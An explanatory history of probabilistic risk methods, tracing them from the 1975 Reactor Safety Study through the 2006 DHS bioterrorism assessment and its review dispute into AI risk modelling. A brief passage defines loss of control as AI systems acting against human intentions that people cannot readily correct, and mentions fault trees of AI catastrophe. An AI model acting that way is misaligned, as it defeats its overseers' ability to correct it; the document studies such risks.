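# How catastrophic risk methods moved from biosecurity and homeland security into AI safety

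## The tools of catastrophic risk analysis

Catastrophic risk analysis is a group of methods for estimating the likelihood and harm of kinds of disaster that have rarely or never happened. Engineers brought the main methods together for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the danger to the American public from nuclear power plant accidents. After 2001 the US government adapted the methods to terrorism, including in a 2006 national assessment of bioterrorism. Some of the people, money and techniques later moved into work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

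Much of that later work concerns global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Existential risk is the subset that includes human extinction. The reactor engineers studied smaller disasters. The worst accident in their results would kill 3,300 people soon after the release of radioactivity, and they put its probability at about one in a billion per plant per year.

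The general approach is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). An analyst breaks an accident or attack into events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities. There are no statistics on a disaster that has never happened, but there may be good records of the events that could lead to it. By 1975, for example, no American commercial water-cooled reactor had melted its fuel, but pumps and valves had failed often enough for engineers to count the failures.

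### The definition of risk

The field's usual definition comes from two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events is a scenario, s, with a probability, p, and a measure of damage, x. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

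R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1, 2, ..., N

Suppose an analyst finds three scenarios for a chemical plant, no two of which can happen in the same year. The analyst lists them from least to most severe, then adds up their yearly probabilities starting from the most severe. The running total at each scenario is the chance of a year with at least that much damage.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths | Chance of at least that many deaths |
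|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1101 |
| Large leak | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0101 |
| Explosion upwind of a city | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

Kaplan and Garrick called the plot of the last column against deaths a risk curve. They objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it discards most of this information. Under that formula, the large leak and the explosion both come to one expected death per year, though a city could recover far more easily from the leak. The objection matters a great deal to people who study global catastrophes, because they study the rare and enormous events at the far end of the curve.

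Kaplan and Garrick also had to define probability for events that have never occurred. They used "frequency" only for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give the scale a fixed meaning, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a blindfolded person would have that the next coupon they draw will be numbered 632 or lower, and it means the same for a horse race or a reactor. This lets an analyst assign a probability to a unique event, and that probability depends on what the analyst knows. A man who does not know that someone has put a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching for his letters. Two people with different information can therefore assign different probabilities to the same event without either making an error.

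The obvious weakness of any such analysis is that it leaves out scenarios nobody thought of. Critics had raised this objection to the *Reactor Safety Study*, and Kaplan and Garrick accepted it. They proposed adding an "other" category to the table for everything the analyst had not thought of, and estimating its probability. They noted that the analyst always has one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet. If it had, it would already be on the list. They added that incompleteness is not an argument against building reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too.

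That last argument holds only if the unlisted scenarios weigh about equally on every option, but a technology used for decades has had more time for unexpected problems to emerge than a new one. The value of a clean record also depends on its length. American reactors of the kind under study had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. A record of that length would be clean 99 per cent of the time if the true rate were one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 90 per cent of the time if the rate were ten times higher, so it was only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

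### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree shows how a particular bad outcome could come about. The analyst writes the outcome, or "top event", at the top and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Logic gates join the causes. An AND gate means that every cause must occur for the event above it to happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough.

Each gate has its own arithmetic. When two events A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other, the rules are:

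P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The OR rule works by finding the chance that neither event happens and subtracting it from one.

A hypothetical machine overheats if its coolant stops flowing and its backup cooling also fails. The coolant stops if the pump breaks down, which has a probability of 0.1 in a given year, or if a valve sticks shut, which has a probability of 0.2. The probability of losing the flow is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.3, which double-counts the cases where the pump and valve both fail. The backup fails with a probability of 0.3 when needed. Because overheating requires losing both the flow and the backup, its probability is 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084, or about one in twelve.

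The tree is often more useful than the final number. A pump that never broke down would lower the probability of overheating only to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Halving the backup's failure rate would lower it to 0.042, because overheating always requires the backup to fail. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, pump with backup and valve with backup.

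All of this assumes that the events are independent. If one power cut can stop both the pump and the backup, the analyst has to multiply the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given the first. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls this more general rule essential to all such computations.

An event tree runs in the other direction, starting from one initial failure and branching at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. For the same machine, the initial failure is the loss of coolant flow, which has a probability of 0.28. The backup works with a probability of 0.7, in which case nothing further happens. If it fails, the machine overheats and gives off toxic fumes, which the building contains nine times out of ten. Multiplying along the branches gives 0.196 for a harmless interruption, 0.0756 for damage inside the building and 0.0084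 for fumes that reach the neighbours. These add up to the original 0.28, and each outcome is a scenario with a probability and a consequence that can be entered in Kaplan and Garrick's table.

The reactor engineers had planned to use only fault trees. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they soon found that fault trees worked well for predicting the failure of a single system but poorly for analyzing accidents in which many safety systems affected one another. So they used event trees to lay out thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees to work out how likely each system in those accidents was to fail.

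### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

Trees become unwieldy when one factor affects many others. A Bayesian network avoids this by representing each uncertain event once, as a node, with arrows to the events that depend on it. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, which gives the chance of the event for every combination of outcomes of the events it depends on. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized these networks in the 1980s.

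They are particularly useful for updating the probabilities of other events after one has been observed. Suppose an operator of the machine above sees that the coolant has stopped. Before that, the chance of a broken pump was 0.1 and the chance of stopped flow was 0.28. A broken pump always stops the flow, so the chance of a broken pump is now 0.1 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.36. If the operator then finds the valve stuck shut, the chance drops back to 0.1, because the stuck valve would have stopped the flow on its own. Software can do the same updating across a network of hundreds of nodes.

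*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of 22 specialists, describes limitations of the approach. The tables grow exponentially with the number of factors. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a table with 1,024 rows, and someone has to supply a probability for each row. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, which makes it awkward to represent two things that keep changing each other, such as attack and defence.

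*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) explains that an influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions added. It shows what somebody should do. Paté-Cornell's example is a person deciding whether to go hiking tomorrow. The diagram has a rectangle for the decision, ovals for the uncertain weather and the rain on the trail, and a trapezoid for the pleasure of the hike. The hiker must also say how much each outcome is worth. If a dry hike is worth 10, a wet one −5 and a day at home 2, then with a 40 per cent chance of rain, hiking has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 5) = 4, and the hiker should go. At 70 per cent it falls to −0.5, and staying at home is better. The values assigned to the outcomes are preferences, which cannot be derived from evidence about the weather. Paté-Cornell insists on keeping them out of the risk estimate,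 so that people who want different things can still agree on the odds.

### Expert elicitation

Some events have no record from which to estimate a probability, so the analyst has to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. In a typical exercise, a facilitator defines the event precisely, shows the experts whatever evidence exists, and asks each for an estimate and a range. There are several competing methods for pooling the answers. When the experts disagree, the analyst can weight their answers by credibility or bring the experts together to compare their reasons. The analyst then uses the results in a tree or network like any other probabilities.

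Paté-Cornell describes expert opinion as both essential and controversial. Experts may not know the limits of their own knowledge, and some skew their answers toward the decision they want. She advises asking them only about the parts of a problem in which they have real experience. A valve engineer, for example, can say much more about valves than about the chance of a national disaster. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Expert elicitation is therefore weakest on wholly new dangers, where analysts have the least other evidence.

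### The *Reactor Safety Study*

In March 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the odds of a major accident by adding up the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures. Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

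The work took three years and 60 people, and cost about four million dollars. The team borrowed its fault trees and event trees from the Defense Department and NASA, and Boeing supplied fault-tree specialists. They analysed two plants in detail, then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected to be running by 1980. They concluded that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant.

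*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock, recounts how critics attacked the calculations of Rasmussen's team until the commission appointed a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the summary hid the uncertainty. The commission disavowed the summary in 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to the risk. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the commission's chairman was describing it as important to licensing, inspections and new designs. The tools became standard because they had identified the right weaknesses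 in the plant, though this did not show that the calculated odds were accurate.

These methods also suited nuclear reactors. A reactor has a fixed design, and its parts resemble parts used elsewhere, including in the Navy's submarines, so engineers could find failure rates for them. Engineers can also estimate how often operators make mistakes. Most importantly, the parts fail without intent, so publishing a fault tree that shows a stuck valve would be disastrous does not make valves stick more often.

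Many critics of the WASH-1400 study asked for an estimate of the risk of sabotage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) replied that no comprehensive method existed for estimating the probability of sabotage against any target. The study team gave no probability, but argued that a saboteur could cause nothing worse than the worst accident already in the study.

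### Threats from AI, and how to recognise a borrowed method

Researchers apply these tools to several kinds of danger from AI. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI, for example by using it to plan a biological attack or break into a power company's network. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that people cannot readily correct. Accumulating harm comes from many small changes in institutions or markets, with no single attack or accident. For example, a country's officials might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take them back.

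The categories can overlap, since a criminal might release an AI agent on purpose and then lose control of it. They have also received unequal attention. Jackson and colleagues limit their research agenda to catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and leave out topics such as worker displacement.

Similar methods alone don't show that AI researchers borrowed from homeland security or biosecurity. They could have learned to draw fault trees, for example, from an engineering textbook. Three things count here as evidence of a transfer: the same person worked in both fields, the same funder paid for work in both, or the later work explicitly cites the earlier. A common funder is the weakest evidence about method, because a foundation can support mathematical modelling in one field and policy research in another. A citation is more direct, but unless the later authors say what they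 took from the earlier work, it shows only that they knew of it.

Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree of how a highly advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. In introducing the technique, they cited both Rasmussen's work on power plants and a 2010 paper on homeland security risk. Jackson and colleagues instead borrowed directly from nuclear engineering, naming the *Reactor Safety Study* itself as a particular inspiration.

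## Homeland security adopts reactor-safety methods, 2001 to 2006

The reactor engineers could leave out the probability of sabotage because they were studying accidents. After the autumn of 2001, the US government had to compare different kinds of deliberate attack. On 11 September hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, and over the following weeks letters containing anthrax spores killed five more. *A U.S. Biodefense Strategy Primer*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, traces the need for a comprehensive biodefence strategy to those letters.

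There were far more possible attacks than anyone could defend against. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, wrote that people had proposed many attack scenarios and responses, but that the responses were hard to judge without some measure of the risks. Asking specialists to rank the threats directly did not solve the problem, because some of the bioterrorism experts interviewed for the paper concentrated more on biological threats than the nuclear weapons experts did, and some experts admitted that they had not really considered how likely the less familiar attacks were.

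In April 2004 President George W. Bush approved Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10). Its public version, the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), reports that since the attacks the government had stockpiled enough smallpox vaccine for every American, placed sensors for biological agents in major cities, and increased the health department's funding for bioterrorism research thirty-fold. The White House put total investment in biodefence since 2001 at more than $10 billion.

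The directive made the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responsible for two kinds of assessment. Routine assessments would set priorities for research, development, planning and preparedness. A senior-level "net assessment" would review progress, look for gaps and recommend how to move money between parts of the programme. The public text gives no timetable beyond the word "periodic", but California Healthline reported in *Bush Administration Releases Unclassified Version of Bioterrorism Preparedness Directive* that DHS was to assess the risks every two years and carry out the net assessment every four. The public text also doesn't specify how the department should calculate a risk.

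### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Many terrorism researchers used a formula with three terms, which others applied to AI in 2026:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequence

The risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt define each term in a technical note that DHS (2008) commissioned. The threat is the probability that somebody attempts an attack with a given weapon on a given target. The vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds. The consequence is the loss if it does, including deaths, injuries and economic damage. Analysts often convert these losses into a single unit such as dollars.

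Suppose a port has a 2 per cent chance of an attack in a given year, the attack has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. If better fences cut the chance of success to 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to $4 million, so the fences are worth up to $6 million a year.

For a single scenario, the product of the first two terms is the probability in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, and the third term is the damage. Their objection to reducing risk to a single product also applies here.

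Ezell and von Winterfeldt call the probability of attack by far the hardest term to assess, because it depends on what terrorists want and are able to do. They argue that relative judgments are easier. An expert may be unable to estimate the chance that a certain group will set off a radiological weapon within ten years, but still be confident that the group is more likely to set off a radiological weapon than a nuclear one. If the expert can also say how many times more likely, that is enough to compare the two risks, though not to tell how large either is.

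The terms can also affect one another. The attackers might give up or choose a different port because of the new fences. Ezell and von Winterfeldt accept that analysts must reassess the probability of attack whenever the defences change.

### A model of the attackers' choices

Paté-Cornell and her Stanford colleague Seth Guikema had tried to calculate the probability of each attack from the attackers' goals. Their model combined PRA with decision analysis and elements of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. They drew it as an influence diagram that linked a terrorist group's aims, money, skills and materials to its choice of weapon, target and means of delivery, and those choices to American intelligence, countermeasures and losses.

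The calculation starts with how attractive each type of attack is to a group. American analysts estimate the group's own opinion of its chance of success, and multiply it by the value that the group would place on succeeding. They then assume that the group chooses among the types of attack in proportion to their attractiveness, A:

P(type i, given that the group attacks) = Aᵢ ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + ... + Aₙ)

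If one attack has an attractiveness of 6 and the only alternative has 2, the group chooses the first with a probability of 0.75. Paté-Cornell and Guikema spread the probability over the alternatives partly because analysts do not know exactly what the group wants. If they did, they could predict that it would choose its favourite.

The analysts multiply this result by the probability that the group attacks at all, their own estimate of the attack's chance of success, and the harm to the United States. They add up the results for every group, then repeat the calculation with each countermeasure in place to see whether the reduction in expected harm justifies the cost.

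The paper illustrates the method with invented numbers for a group of Islamic fundamentalists and a group of disgruntled Americans. It measures harm on an arbitrary scale.

| Type of attack | Chance that the fundamentalist group picks it, if it attacks | Harm if it succeeds | Expected harm from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | 0.01 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Smallpox | 0.31 | 100 | 8.6 |
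| Repeated conventional attacks on cities | 0.47 | 10 | 2.1 |
| "Dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material | 0.21 | 10 | 0.18 |

Conventional attacks are the most likely, but a warhead attack has the highest expected harm. The fundamentalist group has a 40 per cent chance of attacking in the period, and the analysts give a warhead attack a 50 per cent chance of success, so the expected harm of a warhead attack is 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 20.

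That result is very sensitive to the warhead's chance of success, which the analysts in the example put at 50 per cent but assume the group itself would put at only 1 per cent. If the analysts had also used 1 per cent, the warhead's expected harm would have been 0.4, behind smallpox and conventional attacks. Paté-Cornell and Guikema presented their numbers only as an illustration and considered the structure of the reasoning more important than the ranking.

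A fuller version has a separate diagram for each side. The attackers' diagram includes their beliefs about how the United States will respond, and the American diagram uses the results of the attackers' diagram as probabilities. After each period, the analysts update both diagrams because each side may have learned something about the other.

This assumes that terrorists pursue consistent goals and weigh their chances sensibly. Paté-Cornell and Guikema acknowledged that people often do neither. They considered prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose under risk, but noted that it would need more complex data about the attackers' preferences.

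### A university centre for terrorism risk

In November 2003 DHS announced its first university "center of excellence", the Center for Risk and Economic Analysis of Terrorism Events (CREATE) at the University of Southern California. Government Executive's *Homeland Security unveils first 'center of excellence'* (2003) describes the center's subject as risk analysis and the economic impact of terrorist threats. DHS provided $12 million over three years for models that would apply to many threats and targets. The university's partners included the University of Wisconsin at Madison and New York University.

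According to SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy, the centre was to emphasise protecting electrical power, transportation, telecommunications and other critical infrastructure. The university offered its experience with natural disasters, system safety and nuclear threats. Randolph Hall, from the engineering school, and von Winterfeldt, from the school of policy and planning, directed CREATE. Von Winterfeldt and a colleague, Heather Rosoff, later used event trees to trace how dirty-bomb attacks on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach could succeed or fail. CREATE also reviewed the method used in the government's first national bioterrorism assessment.

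### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006

DHS produced that assessment in response to HSPD-10. Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Columbus, Ohio, carried out the analysis. The report is classified, but DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* gives a detailed public account of how the model worked.

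DHS named reactor-safety research as the basis for its biodefence risk analysis. It cited a 1991 set of probabilistic risk assessment case studies and a 1994 tutorial, both Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that built on the *Reactor Safety Study*. In slides that DHS later released, Richard Denning of Battelle called the event-tree method "a direct extension" of the one used for nuclear power plants, and defined risk with Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

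According to Denning's slides, the assessment did not use fault trees. Most steps in a biological attack had no failure records like those for pumps and valves, so Battelle relied mainly on specialists' judgment.

The model covered 28 biological agents and the conditions that DHS expected between 2006 and 2010. The event tree for each agent followed an attack through 17 stages in six phases. In the first five phases, the attackers planned the attack, acquired the agent, produced it, transported and stored it, and carried out the attack. In the sixth, the authorities might detect what had happened. Twelve stages represented decisions by the attackers, and the other five represented chances for the authorities to stop or detect them.

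Four categories of attacker and eight kinds of target make 32 possible paths, and each later stage at least doubles the number. Multiplying the branches at all 17 stages gives about 35.8 million paths for one agent, which agrees with Battelle's figure of more than 35 million for anthrax. The National Research Council wrote of as many as 350 million paths per agent, apparently because its committee added an eighteenth stage with ten possible ranges of consequences.

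Many of these paths ended early, for example because the police intervened or the attackers failed to make the agent. Battelle counted 2.2 million paths for anthrax in which nobody stopped the attackers, but only 870,000 of these had a probability above zero. The final DHS report gave lower totals, which ranged from 1,184 to 192,928 scenarios per agent.

All the paths for an agent drew on as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities, because each stage depended on only some of the earlier ones. The probability of choosing a particular kind of target, for instance, depended only on the category of attacker, so that stage needed 32 numbers. Once attackers had chosen an agent, a typical path might have a probability of about one in ten billion and lead to tens of thousands of deaths. Such a path would contribute a few millionths of an expected death, and the computer added up these contributions over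 all the paths.

### How specialists supplied the probabilities

A panel of 12 senior intelligence analysts provided the judgments that depended on intelligence. Federal health agencies supplied data on the agents and their effects on people. Battelle estimated the frequency of attacks by combining international historical records with intelligence. According to the National Research Council, most of the subject specialists for the 2006 assessment came from Battelle.

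Battelle had first planned to ask the specialists a series of conditional questions, such as how likely attackers were to choose option A and, if they did not choose A, how likely they were to choose B. For each answer, the specialist would give a best estimate and a range. The specialists found it difficult to think in this way, so they instead gave probabilities for all the options at a stage together. Battelle then converted these into the series of two-way splits that its software needed.

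A demonstration of the software planned for the next assessment shows how an expert's comparisons become probabilities. The expert judges one of four options the most likely and rates the others 25, 50 and 75 per cent less likely than that one. The relative weights are then 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.5, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

To estimate which agent attackers would choose, Battelle combined two sets of judgments. The intelligence analysts made a rough ranking, based mainly on familiarity with each agent. Battelle's own specialists made a more detailed assessment of the agents' characteristics. The formula gave more weight to the intelligence analysts:

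Selection probability = (analysts' estimate)^0.6 × (Battelle's estimate)^0.4

If the analysts gave an agent a probability of 0.5 and Battelle gave it 0.1, the formula gives about 0.26, before any rescaling to make the probabilities of all agents sum to one. An ordinary average with the same weights would give 0.34. Multiplying favours agents that both groups consider plausible, and any agent that either group puts at zero ends up with a probability of zero.

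These estimates could strongly affect the final ranking. According to the National Research Council, the three agents that seemed most likely to be chosen had a combined probability of about 80 per cent. An agent could therefore rank high because it was especially deadly or because the specialists expected terrorists to choose it, and the type of chart that was published did not show which reason applied.

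### From 500 trees to one ranking

The specialists were uncertain about their probabilities, so Battelle represented each probability as a range with some values more likely than others. The computer then drew 500 sets of values from these ranges and calculated a complete event tree with each set. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which analysts had earlier applied to reactor safety. The computer divided each range into 500 equally likely slices and took one value from every slice, so the sample covered extremes that purely random draws might have missed.

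Separate models estimated how many people would fall ill or die in each scenario, accounting for medical treatment and, for contagious agents, the spread of disease. These models also produced a range of outcomes, because the same attack could kill different numbers of people depending on factors such as the weather. Battelle kept the variation within each tree, which came from chance, separate from the variation among the 500 trees, which came from the specialists' limited knowledge of the right probabilities.

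For each agent, the main chart showed the average expected number of deaths, with a low estimate at the 5th percentile and a high one at the 95th. Before presenting these results, DHS divided them all by the total average risk from the 28 agents:

Relative risk of an agent = its average risk ÷ the sum of the average risks of all agents

The averages for the 28 agents therefore added up to one. Readers could see that one agent was, for example, ten times as risky as another, but not whether the first was expected to kill ten people a year or ten thousand. The report omitted the total DHS had divided by, so nobody could recover the original numbers from it.

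DHS (2008) explained that it reported relative risks because its customers, officials at the White House and in the department, had asked for them. The 2006 report presented risk without units partly because bioterrorism estimates were so uncertain. DHS also noted that it could easily remove the final division. A relative scale was a reasonable way to decide which agent needed a vaccine first, and it avoided giving false precision to a death toll.

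The chart was much less useful for deciding how much to spend on biodefence altogether. If three agents were expected to kill 60, 30 and 10 people a year, their relative risks would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new alarm system that cut the deaths from every agent to a third would lower the expected deaths to 20, 10 and 3.3 but leave the relative risks unchanged. The National Research Council used a similar example to point out that a great improvement in the country's defences would not change the results. Officials also could not use the chart to compare bioterrorism with other dangers.

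DHS also ran a simpler analysis in parallel that scored the agents against several criteria without a large event tree. DHS reported that this analysis confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the main model's priorities. This suggests that most of the ranking did not depend on the details of the tree, though both methods could have been wrong about what terrorists would do.

### Human choices as chance events

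The model treated an attacker's decision as a chance event, as a reactor study treats a valve that might stick. It assigned each option a probability and calculated the possible results. It treated the decisions of the country's defenders the same way. The National Research Council contrasted this with a decision tree, in which a person can choose the option that best serves a goal.

If scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was much deadlier than anyone had thought, DHS could raise the number of deaths in its consequence model, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same. In Paté-Cornell and Guikema's model, that probability would rise, because the agent would become more attractive to a group that wanted to kill many people and knew of the discovery.

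DHS denied that it had ignored attackers' ability to think and plan. The intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before estimating probabilities, and had evidence of how terrorists behaved. Their estimates could therefore reflect a good understanding of an adversary at the time. But the model could not update those estimates when defences changed. Specialists would have to supply new ones, and because the assessment was due every two years, attackers might have that long to adapt before the model accounted for it. The model's inability to update the estimates became a central objection in 2008, when the National Research Council advised against using the assessment.

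## The dispute over attackers who adapt, 2007 to 2012

The National Research Council's review committee first met in August 2006, for two days of briefings with DHS, Battelle, CREATE and the White House. Its *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) was fairly favourable. The members had not yet read the assessment itself, but they judged from the briefings that DHS had mostly followed accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety, and they encouraged the department to build on its work.

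The final 2008 report was much harsher. The National Research Council advised officials not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it, and not to extend the method to chemical or radioactive weapons. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, a presidential directive of January 2007 had already required DHS to produce a single assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by July 2008.

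### The committee's objections

In 2007 the committee wrote that engineers had not developed event trees for opponents who respond to each other's defences, or to the early successes and failures of their own plans. Such opponents are called adaptive adversaries, or "intelligent adversaries" in the homeland security literature. By 2008 the committee had concluded that, in decisions this complex, the probability that terrorists choose a course of action should be an output of the analysis, not an input. To supply that probability directly, a specialist would have to work through all the attackers' alternatives and their likely results, and the committee saw no evidence that anyone had done this.

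Five members of the committee, led by its chair, Gregory Parnell of the US Military Academy at West Point, used the attacks of 11 September as an analogy in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to it choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant, although the hijackers were not choosing at random.

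The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an event tree adds up the contributions of all its paths, and a tiny estimate for one path does not make the total too low. The total would have been too low only if the experts had thought an attack on that scale was unlikely by any route. Analysts who modelled al-Qaeda's goals could have made the same mistake.

Fixed probabilities cause a clearer problem when the defences change. In an example with invented numbers, a group is certain to attack by one of two routes. Route A would kill 1,000 people on average and route B would kill 800. Specialists give A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. For the same money, the government can either halve deaths from route A or buy hospital equipment that cuts deaths from both routes by a quarter.

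| Defence | Deaths by route A | Deaths by route B | Expected deaths with fixed probabilities | Deaths if attackers pick the worst route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Halve route A | 500 | 800 | 560 | 800 |
| Hospital equipment | 750 | 600 | 720 | 750 |

With fixed probabilities, halving the deaths from route A lowers the expected deaths from (0.8 × 1,000) + (0.2 × 800) = 960 to (0.8 × 500) + (0.2 × 800) = 560, saving 400 lives. Attackers who always pick the deadliest route would switch to B, so the same defence would save only 200. The hospital equipment saves fewer lives than this defence when the probabilities are fixed, but 50 more when the attackers can switch.

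The committee also thought the model was more detailed than the evidence allowed. For contagious diseases, DHS modelled how people moved between being susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. The committee said that the data to support this level of detail did not exist for any agent on the list. In a passage that DHS quotes from the draft report, the committee recalled that even for smallpox, several prominent modellers had disagreed after 2001 about which responses to a possible epidemic would be adequate. They needed years to trace the disagreement to their assumptions about how soon patients become infectious and how quickly health officials act.

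The committee also objected to the ranges that specialists gave for their probabilities. If a specialist thinks an attack's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the overall chance is 0.2, and the expected number of deaths is the same as if the specialist had said 0.2. The committee therefore recommended asking for single probabilities. DHS answered that the ranges showed leaders how uncertain the ranking was, and that without them officials would have accepted a simple numbered list as sound. The committee was right that the averages can be calculated without the ranges, but an official needs the ranges to judge whether the third agent is really riskier than the fourth.

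The committee found one plain mistake, in the formula for repeated attacks. If a first attack succeeds, each further attack succeeds with probability p, and the first failure ends the series, the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − p). Battelle had used 1 + p ÷ (1 + p)², and later offered 1 + p ÷ (1 − p)² as a correction. With p at 0.9, which the committee chose only for illustration, the right answer is 10, while Battelle's formulas give 1.25 and 91. The committee added that even the right formula would be of little use, because a first attack would change every probability in the tree.

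The assessment also did little to help officials choose between defences. They could not enter a new vaccine purchase and see how the risk changed. An analyst had to alter the assumptions for them, which caused a significant delay. Banks, a Duke University statistician who sat on the committee, said in the talk *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)* that the whole model took several days to run. According to DHS, the event tree took only minutes to solve, and the models of consequences used most of the computing time.

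### The department's reply

DHS replied in 2008, after reading a draft. The department accepted many of the recommendations and had already adopted some for its next assessment, but it saw no reason to discard the 2006 results. It asked why a method that the committee had called "adequate but incomplete" in 2007 was now unfit for use. The committee said its view had changed because it had received the full assessment only after the interim report. DHS cited security records showing that it had sent copies to Parnell, another member and the Academies' headquarters in October 2006. It also argued that the first briefings had covered most of what the committee now objected to.

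DHS searched the draft for the "mathematical errors" that the committee said had corrupted the results, and found three candidates. It accepted only one as an error, the formula for repeated attacks. DHS said this error had no effect because the published risks were relative. That is true if the error changed every agent's risk by the same proportion.

The committee had also suggested that the probabilities at a branching point might not add up to one. Battelle's two-way splits prevented this. If the computer draws 0.5 for the first of three options and then gives the second 40 per cent of what remains, the options receive 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

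DHS also accused the committee of reviewing the wrong disease model. In 2006 DHS had used the model the committee criticised for only the 6 contagious agents out of 28, and was considering it for all 28 in 2008. DHS traced much of the criticism to an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had heard most of one presentation about the 2008 plans. The committee kept its recommendation in the final report.

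The National Research Council's final report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, softened two statements in the draft that DHS had disputed. The draft said the assessment did not consider intelligent adversaries at all, which the final report changed to "does not properly model" them. The draft also said Parnell's proposed replacement would resolve all the major deficiencies, while the final report says only that it has the potential to.

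DHS's main argument was that the committee's alternatives assumed attackers knew too much. In these alternatives, terrorists choose whatever will cause the most damage, so they must be able to work out which early choices lead to the worst results. DHS pointed out that the US government could not always predict this itself after a decade of modelling, and it did not expect terrorists to have better models. A realistic model would need to represent the damage that attackers expected to cause, and DHS said that nobody had that information. Later analysts could not safely assume that an AI system's models would be no better than the government's.

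But the intelligence analysts who estimated the probabilities for the 2006 assessment faced the same gap. Anyone who judges that a group will prefer one agent to another must have some idea of what the group expects from each. The committee wanted this reasoning written into the model, where others could check and change it, while DHS was content to leave it implicit in the analysts' judgment. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had defended the department on this point at a 2007 meeting, saying that analysts could well have taken the attackers' intelligence into account.

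Ezell and von Winterfeldt polled seven specialists for DHS in May 2008 to show that the wider profession did not share the committee's view. Five, including Garrick and Paté-Cornell, agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for analysing terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to add other methods.

The poll settled little. The seven answered a question about PRA in general and may not have been familiar with the 2006 assessment. Ezell and von Winterfeldt also defined PRA broadly enough to include decision trees and influence diagrams, which the committee favoured. Paté-Cornell's model had calculated the attackers' choices from their goals, so her support for PRA was not support for fixed probabilities.

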